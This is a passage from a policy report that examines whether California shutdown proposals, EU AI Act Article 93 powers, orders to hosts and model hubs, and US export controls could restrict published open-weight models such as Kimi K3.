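Open-model developers and industry groups objected to the broader reading. The software industry association SIIA (2024) and its allies complained that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and could be liable for uses "over which they have no control". The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI, pointed out in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that a developer no longer controls a model once someone else downloads it. It wanted legislators to work out how open models could be shut down before requiring it. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit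 or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, opponents also feared that companies such as Meta would stop publishing weights to reduce their liability, leaving start-ups that couldn't afford to train their own models with nothing to build on.

Wiener replied that the duty applied only to models in the developer's possession and that he would amend the bill to make this clear, as Transformer's *Wiener* reports. He also promised that developers would not be liable for a model that someone else had substantially retrained. By June, he had amended the shutdown duty as promised. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the new wording, which replaced "a person" with the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster (a very large group of connected processors). It also excluded models obtained under a licence that the developer neither granted "on a discretionary basis" nor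 negotiated separately. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* attributes the change to worries that only closed models could meet the requirement.

The June wording suited a model that everyone receives on the same terms, but it would have been harder to apply to one like Kimi K3. Most people could use K3 under its standard licence, so their copies would have been excluded. Copies held by the large hosts that must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot might not have been. If one of those hosts ran K3 on a computing cluster, Moonshot could have needed a contractual right to make the host stop running it.

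The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then proposed another change to the bill, removing the exemption for models that developers had certified as safe, so that every covered model would need a shutdown capability. In a version from that period, summarised by the European Audiovisual Observatory, the rule that developers had to shut down only what they controlled seemed to apply only to derivatives. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied that rule to the covered models themselves as well.

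| Version of SB 1047 | What a full shutdown had to stop |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | All copies and derivatives held by "a person", possibly anyone |
| June 2024 | Copies held by the original developer or a cluster operator, except those obtained under a standard public licence |
| Summer 2024 | Training, the model itself, and derivatives under the developer's control |
| As passed, August 2024 | Training, models and derivatives, with the last two limited to those "controlled by a developer" |

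The final version of SB 1047 excluded copies outside the developer's control from its shutdown requirement. It counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, and the requirement covered only derivatives the developer controlled, so it didn't cover a copy downloaded to someone else's computer. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* reaches the same conclusion and explicitly mentions open-weight models.

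### What SB 1047 still required of open developers

SB 1047 did not let any state official order a shutdown directly. The developer had to write its own safety protocol. Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future* (2024) notes that this protocol had to describe when the developer would carry out a full shutdown. If a developer broke the law, the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction. If the violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety, the state could also seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat violation.

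Under the bill, most of the developer's responsibility for published weights came before release. The developer had to test whether other people's modifications could make the model dangerous, and could not release it if there was an unreasonable risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. After the June amendment, these requirements probably mattered more to open-model developers than the shutdown duty did. On 8 August, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener that they shared the bill's goals but that it still needed changes to avoid harming the open-source community.

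The final text also had a gap that its drafters probably did not intend. A retrained model counted as a new covered model if the retraining used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. If the retraining used less computing power, the model counted as a derivative, but again only if the retraining cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the text put a copy retrained for $5,000 in neither category.

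Operators of computing clusters had a separate duty to be able to cut off a customer's training or use of models, but only when the customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. Somebody running the smallest compressed version of K3 on eight processors would not have come close. At 400 trillion useful operations a second each, those processors would need about 1,000 years to perform 10^26 operations.

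Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could also be dangerous, and ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. SB 53, which he signed a year later, does not require developers to maintain an off switch. An earlier draft of SB 53 would only have required them to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

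### California's recommendations of November 2026

Newsom returned to the subject after AI agents broke into several companies' systems. On 18 September he signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which required the state's Government Operations Agency to consult national experts and recommend changes to the law. The agency had to consider whether a "kill switch" for frontier models was technically feasible and likely to work. An independent organisation would check the switch continually.

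The state published the recommendations on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown "in an emergency". The governor's list does not define an emergency or name the official who would give the order. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) describes the power as a backup in case a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.

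Neither the executive order nor the governor's list mentions open weights. A power that depends on a company's refusal would be hard to use on open-weight models, because a developer that closes its own service and explains that it can't stop other people's copies hasn't refused anything. The verification duty, like the AI Kill Switch Act's duty to maintain a shutdown capability, raises the question of whether it covers copies the developer doesn't control. A test that covered every copy would in effect ban open-weight models. The legislature could avoid that by reusing the words "controlled by a developer" from SB 1047.

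It is also unclear which companies a state shutdown order could cover. The announcement calls for baseline safety standards for all AI companies, but Lost Coast Outpost says developers of large AI systems would have to demonstrate a shutdown capability. If legislators use SB 53's revenue test to define that group, they will leave out many open-weight developers.

The recommendations have no legal force yet. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them to put "real shutdown authority into law".

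### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually its developer. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the EU market before the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

Article 93 lets the Commission request three kinds of action from a provider "where necessary and appropriate":

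- meeting its duties under the Act
- reducing a risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU
- restricting the supply of the model, withdrawing it or recalling it

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request under Article 93. Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, Article 93 doesn't require ten deaths or $100 million in damage first. The Commission must act proportionately, and the provider can challenge its decision in the EU courts.

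The EU procedure is slower than the one Commerce used against Anthropic in June. The Commission may begin with a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Before the Commission requires a measure, the provider normally has at least ten working days to respond, which is long enough for a popular model to spread widely. The Commission can act sooner in an urgent case.

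The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of:

€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million

A smaller company therefore faces a maximum of €15 million, which could be much more than 3% of its turnover. For a company the size of Meta, the maximum would be more than $3 billion. All of Meta's turnover counts, so the Commission doesn't have to work out how much of its advertising revenue comes from AI. But the Act has no daily fine for general-purpose models, so each extra day of delay costs the provider less than it would under the American bill.

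### Withdrawing or recalling a file

The EU AI Act defines withdrawal as any measure "aiming to prevent" an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. It defines recall as any measure that aims to get a system back from its users, take it out of service or disable its use. These definitions resemble those in European product law, under which a shop might stop selling a dangerous toaster (withdrawal) and ask customers to return the ones it has sold (recall).

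Both definitions refer to AI systems, and the Act treats a model as a component of a system. For example, a chatbot is a system, and the weights behind it are part of a model. Article 93 uses the same words for models without redefining them. The Commission and the courts will probably apply the definitions by analogy, but the details are open to dispute.

Withdrawal is fairly easy to apply to a downloadable file. The developer would delete its pages on model hubs and stop supplying the weights. Other people's uploads would remain, and the Commission could not use Article 93 against most uploaders, because they are not providers. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only by using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, and compressing K3 takes far less than that.

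Recall is much harder to apply. Returning a file is pointless if the sender keeps a copy, and a developer can't disable copies on other people's computers. The definition of recall may not cover everyone with a copy, because it refers to systems supplied to "deployers". That term excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, such as a hobbyist running a model at home.

Because both definitions concern what a measure aims to do, a developer might comply by asking users to delete their copies, even if nobody deleted them. This would make the duty possible to meet, but the Commission could then report a successful recall while most copies were still in use.

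### Which duties open-source models escape

The AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. It also exempts those outside the EU from appointing a representative there. Open-source providers must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights, license the model so that people can use, change and distribute it freely, and publish information about how it is built and used. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that require a separate commercial agreement for certain uses. Kimi K3 would probably not qualify because large hosts need Moonshot's permission.

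The exemption ends completely when a model poses "systemic risk", meaning its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. At the computing price from the earlier $800 million example, that much training costs about $14 million. Developers can argue that their model is an exception, and the Commission can classify models below the threshold as systemic risks too.

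The difference makes sense because someone who can inspect a model's weights and read about its design has less need of the paperwork, but publication leaves a dangerous capability just as dangerous and makes later correction harder. A provider of a systemic-risk model must therefore test it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, whatever its licence.

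The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that it will. According to the Act's preamble, early notice is especially important for models planned for open-source release, because the rules may be harder to enforce after release. Notice could give officials time to talk to the developer before publication, but the developer doesn't need their approval to publish.

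### One developer under both sets of rules

Suppose a Chinese developer with no office in Europe has a worldwide turnover of €300 million. It trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of about $280 million, and publishes the weights on Hugging Face for commercial use. Three weeks later, researchers find that the model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus.

If SB 1047 had become law, it would have covered this developer, because the bill had no revenue test and applied regardless of where a developer was based. The developer would have needed the ability to shut down its own service, but not anyone else's copy. If it had skipped reasonable tests before release, the Attorney General could have sought up to $28 million, or 10% of the training cost.

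Under the November 2026 recommendations, California could order an emergency shutdown, which in practice would close the developer's service. Even that power would depend on which companies the legislature chose to cover. If it used SB 53's $500 million revenue test, this developer would not count as large.

The AI Act would clearly apply. Offering a model in the EU as part of a commercial activity counts as placing it on the market even if the download is free, and the Commission's guidelines include models offered through a hub. The model's training compute is 20 times the threshold, so the developer has all the systemic-risk duties and must appoint a representative in the EU. The representative would give the Commission someone to contact, but the Act's fines apply to the developer.

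With the weights published, the Commission's experts could download them and confirm the researchers' finding themselves. To evaluate a hosted model, the Commission needs the provider to give it access.

The Commission could then request a withdrawal. The developer might delete the file everywhere, or it might only block downloads from Europe, since the Commission's power concerns the EU market. In that case, a user in Paris could still get the file through a service that hid her location, or from another person's page. In a recall, the developer would also message the hosts it knew about. If the developer ignored both requests, the maximum fine would be €15 million, about a twentieth of what it spent on training. If it made a serious effort but copies remained, it could argue that it had not acted intentionally or negligently, although the Commission might answer that publishing without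 proper tests was negligent.

A developer can try to avoid the Act by excluding the EU from its licence. Under the Commission's guidelines, if the exclusion is clear, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU becomes the model's provider instead. The Commission could then direct its request at that company, which may be easier to reach than the developer but controls only its own copy.

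### Neither power has reached a published model so far

California has never had the power to order a shutdown of this kind. Its recent lawsuit against OpenAI over attacks by the company's agents relies on existing law and doesn't concern published weights. In the EU, the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, and by early December it had not publicly ordered any published model to be restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Moonshot published K3's weights six days before those powers began, so the Commission could not have used Article 93 to stop the original release.

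The closest European precedent comes from data protection law. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from the Italian versions of Apple's and Google's app stores. The order did not cover the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model, which people in Italy could still download and run on their own computers.

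## Could an order go to model hubs, hosting providers or owners of hardware instead?

DeepSeek could not have recalled other people's copies of R1, but a government could instead send an order to a model hub, a hosting provider or an owner of the hardware that runs a published model. Some users download the weights from a model hub and run them on processors they own or rent. Others pay a hosting provider to run the model for them.

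The table below shows who could receive a US order at each point. The speeds are rough estimates.

| Who receives the order | Legal basis | Likely speed | What the order would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hub | Copyright notices, in some cases | Hours | Earlier downloads and hubs abroad |
| People on file-sharing networks | Lawsuits against those who share the file | Weeks or months | Anyone who hides their address |
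| Hosting provider | AI Kill Switch Act for the largest, if it passes; an executive order under consideration | Minutes to hours | Hosts abroad and renamed versions |
| Cloud company that rents out processors | Export rules for a few foreign uses; customer checks proposed in 2024 | Hours, if it knows which customer to cut off | Customers who conceal what they run |
| Owner of a private machine | A new law against having or using the model | Weeks for each machine | Every machine that nobody has found |

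### Model hubs and file-sharing networks

The obvious first target for an order is Hugging Face, an American company that could delete Moonshot's Kimi K3 page, and the compressed versions under other accounts, within minutes. But US officials don't seem to have any general power to order this. The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover a hub that only stores files. A copyright notice works only against unauthorised copies, and K3's licence lets people share the model. The EU's Digital Services Act has a procedure for ordering websites to remove illegal content, but another law must first make the content illegal.

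Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argued in Tech Policy Press that criminals would find a banned model harder to get than people assume. They would need a hub such as Hugging Face or a cloud company such as Amazon, and a US ban can reach both. His argument is weaker for people who already have the file. Moonshot's page for Kimi K3 also links to ModelScope, a hub that Alibaba runs in China, and Hugging Face can't delete anything there.

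File-sharing networks, which helped spread Meta's LLaMA, are harder to deal with because they have no central server. Investigators can record the internet addresses of people sharing a file and then ask a court to make their internet providers name them. This takes weeks, and people who hide their addresses will often avoid being identified.

### How much hardware a model needs

Having a copy of a model isn't enough to run it. A computer can answer at a useful speed only if it holds all the weights in fast memory, and the amount it needs is:

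memory = number of weights × bytes per weight

A model with a trillion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the owner needs at least seven to hold the weights.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights:

2.8 × 10^12 × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

The actual file is 1.56 terabytes because it stores some weights more precisely, as a user explains on Hugging Face. The weights alone would fill twenty H100s, and the model needs more memory to keep track of each conversation.

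Nvidia's H200 processor has 141 gigabytes of memory, so twelve could hold K3's weights, but they usually come in servers of eight, so a buyer would usually need two servers. Featherless estimates that two cost about $740,000, not including power, cooling and staff. Featherless sells access to K3, so it benefits if running the model privately looks expensive, but its arithmetic is easy to check. The next table uses Featherless's file sizes and its median rental price of $4.29 per processor per hour.

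| Model | Memory for the weights | Processors | Monthly rent | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K3, full version | 1.56 terabytes | 16 H200s | $50,100 | Full |
| K3, compressed | 861 gigabytes | 8 H200s | $25,000 | Worse at long reasoning |
| K3, heavily compressed | 466 gigabytes | 4 H200s | $12,500 | Much worse |
| A model with 8 billion weights, at half a byte each | 4 gigabytes | An ordinary laptop | None | Far below K3 |

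K3's design reduces the amount of calculation but not the memory required. Most of the model consists of 896 sub-networks, called "experts", and each token uses only 16 of them. Nobody can predict which ones the next token will use, so the computer has to keep all 896 in memory.

Someone who is willing to wait can run K3 on cheaper hardware. The model uses about 52 gigabytes of weights for each token, and Featherless assumes that a server's ordinary memory can supply 576 gigabytes a second, which limits the server to about 11 tokens a second. Even at half that speed, it could produce 475,000 tokens a day, the length of several novels. That would be too slow for a good chatbot, but it might suit an attacker who wanted to search a program for flaws over several days. In Hugging Face's *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a user proposes a similar approach with older servers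 and a few graphics processors. Others on Hugging Face have linked 16 small desktop computers to run very large models, though they had not yet got K3 working.

Renting also makes K3 much more accessible than the hardware's purchase price suggests. Sixteen H200s rent for a median price of about $69 an hour, so an attacker could run the full model for 48 hours for about $3,300. Vast.ai, a marketplace for rented processors, advertises suitable hardware on demand. But if the attacker rents, the government at least has a company to contact.

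If a model fits on a laptop, the user may be the only person an order could reach. Ollama and LM Studio, two popular programs for running models at home, build on llama.cpp, which Georgi Gerganov first wrote to run LLaMA on ordinary computers, according to *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026). Orders to hosts and cloud companies are therefore most useful for the largest models. They will probably become less useful for restricting any particular ability, because developers keep making smaller models more capable.

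### How much use passes through a few hosts

Open models account for about a third of AI use, according to Mozilla. Most people who use the largest ones probably do so through a hosting provider. Analysts cited by Outlook Business expect few users to run K3 themselves because of the cost. In a SlashData survey, 79% of developers had adopted open models, but only 51% had them in production, compared with 63% for closed models. The developers complained mostly about deployment, maintenance and infrastructure, which a hosting provider would handle.

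Many companies compete to host published models. Seven providers offered K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day Moonshot published its weights, according to Willison. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) counts 82 providers with traffic there on 26 August. Four of them, Novita, GMICloud, DeepInfra and SiliconFlow, together processed about 2 trillion tokens that day, while Moonshot's own service processed 74 billion. The figures combine all the models each provider offers, so they don't show who handled most of K3's traffic. But they suggest that closing a developer's own service can leave plenty of capacity elsewhere.

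OpenRouter covers only part of the market, though. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), its customers are mainly application developers who want to be able to switch models, and don't include large companies with negotiated contracts. The investment firm Activant Capital estimates that OpenRouter handles 5–10% of the world's AI tokens, and that large companies mostly use the biggest cloud providers.

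OpenRouter's figures can miss much of a hosting company's traffic. Vantage counts about 50 billion tokens a day for Fireworks on OpenRouter, but Fireworks says it serves more than 40 trillion a day in total, about 800 times as many, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*. If that is right, Fireworks alone handles roughly twice the traffic of all 82 providers on OpenRouter combined. Hosting may therefore be much more concentrated than the number of providers suggests, which would make an order to a few large hosts more effective.

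Private use is harder to measure. *Thomson* (2026) describes an in-house system that had processed 370 billion tokens since April 2026. Running GLM-5.2 on it cost the organisation 19.7% less than outside hosts would have charged, so heavy users have a reason to leave hosts even without a shutdown order. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* notes that hosted figures also miss small models that people run on their own machines. No reliable estimate of the private share seems to exist, but the share is probably low for a model like K3 and much higher for one that fits on a laptop.

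### What an order to the largest hosts would achieve

Suppose hosts within reach of US law carry 80% of K3's use, and all of them obey an order to stop. If half of that use moves to hosts abroad, total use falls by:

0.80 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, or 40%

If only a tenth of that use moves to other hosts, total use falls by 72%. The 80% and the fractions that move are guesses, but the example shows that the order's effect depends as much on what customers do next as on the hosts' market share. A bank would probably switch to another model rather than send its data to an unfamiliar host abroad. A small developer on OpenRouter might pick the next provider on the list, unless the government also ordered OpenRouter to remove K3.

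Foreign hosts might not have room for all of a model's users. Hedlin cites an estimate that the United States has 75% of the world's computing capacity. A shortage abroad would limit ordinary use much more than deliberate misuse, because one attacker needs only two servers.

The government could easily find the hosts, since they advertise. Databricks, for example, publishes its terms for Kimi models online. Moonshot should also have a list of the large hosts, because they need its permission to sell K3. The licence sets the threshold at $20 million in revenue, which almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds, according to Interconnected.

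Finding a legal basis would be harder. The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover any host that earned less than $500 million from the model. The Trump administration has considered an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breaches, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). After K3's release, Lawfare described host liability as still under consideration. Nobody can honestly guarantee that a frontier model is secure, so most large hosts would probably drop Chinese models. Such an order would be a lasting restriction based on a model's nationality, and it would not apply to a dangerous American model. The White House's voluntary review framework doesn't provide a legal basis either, because it explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models after release.

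### Recognising K3 under another name

A host could keep running K3 under a different name, or might not realise that a customer's model is a version of it. Fireworks says that more than 95% of its traffic comes from models specialised on customers' own data. An order that mentioned only "Kimi K3" might leave many customised versions of the model running.

A hub or host could automatically block exact copies of the model, because they have the same digital fingerprint. Compressing or retraining the model changes the fingerprint, so an inspector would have to look at the model itself. K3 has 93 layers of calculations and 896 experts, and another model with the same number of each is probably related to it. The inspector could then compare the weights, since light retraining usually changes them only slightly.

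Someone trying to hide the connection could shuffle the order of the experts without changing the model's answers, but the inspector could match up the experts before comparing them. Distillation is much harder to detect, because a new model trained on K3's answers can have a completely different structure and its own weights.

Inspectors who can't see the weights have less to go on. Secret questions of the kind Cheng and colleagues proposed would help only if Moonshot had trained them into K3 before release. Speed and maximum request length are poor clues because hosts offering the same open-weight model differ in both, as well as in price and reliability (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*). Even an industry letter opposing a ban on open weights, published by Microsoft (2026), describes modified versions as "difficult to trace or reverse".

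A simpler solution would be to require hosts to record which published model each customised version started from. They often know this already, because the customer chooses a base model from the host's menu. An order could then cover K3 and every version recorded as coming from it. A customer who uploaded finished weights could lie about their origin, but the inspector's comparisons would be available for those cases.

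### Customer checks for rented processors

A cloud company that only rents out processors may not know which model a customer is running. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify their customers' identities, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*. AGORA lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, and President Trump has revoked one of the two executive orders behind it.

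The rule would also have made cloud companies report some foreign customers. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* shows that this duty concerned transactions that could result in the training of a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. Renting sixteen processors to run K3 would not involve any training. A reporting rule for inference would need a much lower threshold, which would cover many university laboratories and ordinary businesses.

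The US Commerce Department has said that existing export rules can apply to running models as well as training them. Under a May 2025 policy statement, described by Kharon, American companies may need a licence to supply chips or cloud services for Chinese companies' models, but only if they know of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. This would rarely help against an ordinary criminal who briefly rents a server.

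Identity checks would be most useful after an attack. If investigators traced it to a rented machine, the cloud company could tell them who had paid and close the account. Before an attack, the company could warn every customer renting enough memory to run a dangerous model, but it couldn't tell which were running one. Criminals could also use a shell company or someone else's identity, as they do with banks.

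A cloud company would have to inspect its customers' machines to find out what they were running. A hospital that runs an open-weight model to protect its patients' records would have good reason to object. Inspection might not work, because the secure processors that could hide a developer's weights from a computer's owner could also hide a forbidden model from the cloud company. The best compromise is probably for cloud companies to check the identity of anyone renting more than about a terabyte of processor memory, and to require a court order before anyone inspects the contents. The heavily compressed version of K3 would stay below that limit, but it is much less capable.

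### Owners of private machines

The best evidence on private use comes from computers left open to the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 computers running Ollama in 130 countries over 293 days. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the same computer, so the scan could find only machines whose owners had changed that setting, and the true number of private users is probably much larger.

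About a third of these machines were on the largest cloud companies' networks, where an order could reach them. Another third were on home or telecom networks. The researchers couldn't identify the type of network for nearly a fifth. Most of the activity came from 23,000 machines, so officials could start with those, but SentinelLABS concludes that no central action could turn off all the machines.

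Most of these computers probably could not usefully run a model like K3. The most common models had between 8 and 14 billion weights, which need 4 to 7 gigabytes at half a byte each. A government worried only about the largest models could ignore nearly all of these owners.

Stopping a private owner would require a law against having or using the model, and police would usually need a warrant to search the machine. If they seized it, they might find good evidence. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) notes that Ollama keeps the model and the user's data on the computer that runs it, and lists the traces an installation leaves behind. But these traces don't help police find an offline machine.

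### Costs and hosts abroad

Deleting a model costs a host very little, but verifying customers and keeping records takes staff, and small hosts have fewer customers to share the expense. Higher prices would also push heavy users towards their own hardware, where the government would know less about what they were running. Lawmakers could reduce both problems by requiring every host to obey an emergency order but only those offering the most capable models to verify customers and keep records.

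Hosts abroad are the more serious problem. OpenRouter's *Providers* lists companies in the United States, China and Singapore, and a customer in Ohio can use any of them. MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China on narrow, technical dangers that both governments want to prevent. This could work, since the two countries already cooperate against online scams and child abuse networks. China might well order its own hosts to stop a model that helps people make a virus, but it would have less reason to act against one that mainly threatens American computers. Without China's help, the US government would have to rely on measures such as trade blacklists, which limit what American companies can buy from or sell to those hosts.

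## Can export controls or bans on use reach a published model?

Trade blacklists are part of US export law, which the Commerce Department also used against Anthropic in June 2026. Export rules can limit a foreign developer's or host's access to the chips it needs, but they mostly don't apply to a file that is already public. A law against having the model would apply to existing copies, although police would have to find them.

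### The exemption for published information

US export rules cover software and technical information as well as physical goods. But under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified software or technology falls outside the rules once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a website that anyone can visit or putting it in a public library is enough.

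Kimi K3 probably meets this test. Moonshot's licence requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement before they sell access, but this requirement only restricts how they use the model and doesn't stop them from passing on the file. A developer that let people download its weights but forbade them to share copies would have a weaker claim. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) notes that whether an open-weight model is exempt can depend on its licence.

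The exemption has two exceptions, one for some published encryption software and one for files that someone can load straight into a machine to make a gun. Commerce could try to add a third for the weights of dangerous models. Cremean (2026) expects courts to uphold the government's export decisions, though a ban on publishing weights might raise free-speech questions.

A third exception would matter mostly before release. A developer in California would need a licence to post its weights where foreigners could download them, and Commerce could refuse. The exception would do much less after release, because export rules control the movement of a file rather than its use. A company that runs its own copy in Ohio isn't exporting anything unless it shares the weights with a foreign employee. A laboratory in Germany that already has a copy doesn't need to move it. Sending the file from Ohio to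 Germany would break the rules, but the recipient could probably have downloaded it elsewhere.

### The January 2025 rule on closed weights

The U.S. Department of Commerce issued the *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) a week before President Biden left office. The rule mostly concerned chips, but it also added the weights of advanced models trained with more than 10^26 operations to U.S. export controls. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that companies would have needed a licence to send those weights to any other country, with exceptions for lower-risk ones. Later training counted towards the threshold, so a developer couldn't stay below it by splitting the work into stages.

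The rule also covered weights trained abroad on controlled American chips, even if someone later retrained or compressed the model. Suppose a Chinese company used such chips in Thailand to train a model above the threshold and kept the weights private. It would have needed an American licence to send the weights to Beijing. It would not have needed one if it had published them on Hugging Face, because the rule exempted published weights.

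A company from a lower-risk country could store controlled weights in some other countries without an individual licence, but only in a well-protected building. The server area could have no windows, and the site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. A developer that published the same weights would not have had to meet any of these requirements.

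Commerce had a practical reason to exempt published weights, since nobody can contain a model's distribution after its release, as Tech Policy Press points out. Just Security also attributes the exemption partly to the intense backlash against California's SB 1047. The loophole this created was limited, because a company that sells access to a closed model would be unlikely to publish the weights, and so give away its main product, just to avoid a licence.

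The rule put few limits on using a model from abroad. Its conditions for approved foreign data centres did not bar them from offering access to models over the internet or renting out chips for inference. The June 2026 order against Anthropic went further in one respect, by treating a foreigner's access to a hosted model as an export.

The rule never had much effect on model weights. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but a few days before that date the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Tech Policy Press reported in 2026 that Commerce was still not enforcing the weights category.

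### Khawam's chokepoints

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. He argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is something that many people need and only a few companies supply, so a government can restrict it by dealing with those companies.

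Every holder of published weights can supply more copies, so the weights are not a chokepoint. Sherman (2026) notes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls on software and data have historically worked far worse than controls on physical goods. Chips are a much better candidate for a chokepoint. The House Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party says China still can't make enough frontier chips and depends on foreign cloud computing.

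Whether the chip chokepoint works depends on what the government wants to prevent. Training a model with 10^26 operations, at the earlier assumption of 400 trillion useful operations a second per processor, takes:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 processor-seconds, or about 69 million processor-hours

A developer would need about 32,000 processors to finish training a model in 90 days, but running the full version of K3 takes only 16. A smuggler or a careless cloud company could easily supply 16, while 32,000 would be much harder to hide. Chip controls are therefore a reasonable way to slow the development of new models, but they are poorly suited to stopping people from using a model that has already been published.

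Export controls can be slow even against large buyers. On 24 November 2026, the US Commerce Department added a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba and six companies linked to the cloud provider Megaspeed to the Entity List because it suspected them of diverting advanced chips to China. Exporters now need a licence to send them AI chips and other controlled technology. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that the investigation began in 2024 and that officials asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list the next month, about 17 months before the government acted. A cooperating supplier can thus act much faster than the government can list a company, but neither step disables chips that a customer already has.

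Chip controls can also encourage developers to publish. Webster (2026) explains in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese companies with limited access to chips find it hard to serve users while training their next models. If they publish the weights, other companies can provide the computing power to serve users. Tighter chip controls could therefore delay new Chinese models but make their developers more willing to publish the weights.

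An August 2026 essay in Just Security argues that export controls may gain time but can't determine who leads in AI once development spreads through open-weight releases. That time may still be enough for a government worried about cyberattacks. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier. If chip controls added three months to that gap, software companies would have seven to ten months to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws in their software before a similar open-weight model appeared.

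Khawam's argument therefore holds up well for models that developers have not yet trained. For K3, export controls could reduce the supply of hardware to large foreign hosts, but they would hardly affect an attacker who needs only two servers.

### What Washington threatened and did

By June 2026, a panel of US government departments had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List. The Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026) in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

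The pressure increased after Moonshot announced K3. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company of buying servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and using more of these chips in Thailand, probably to train its models. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that he also said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model and switched between access methods to avoid detection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table."

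Distillation probably explains only part of K3's ability. Uren cites Dean Ball of OpenAI and the researcher Nathan Lambert, who both doubt that it accounts for K3's performance. The dates also support their view. The public could use Fable 5 for three days in June and again from 1 July, so Moonshot had less than three weeks with it before announcing K3 on 16 July. Moonshot could have distilled other American models for longer.

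If Kratsios is right about the chips, the government would have good grounds to punish Moonshot and its suppliers. But a violation during training would not remove the exemption for published weights. Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July, within a week of the threats.

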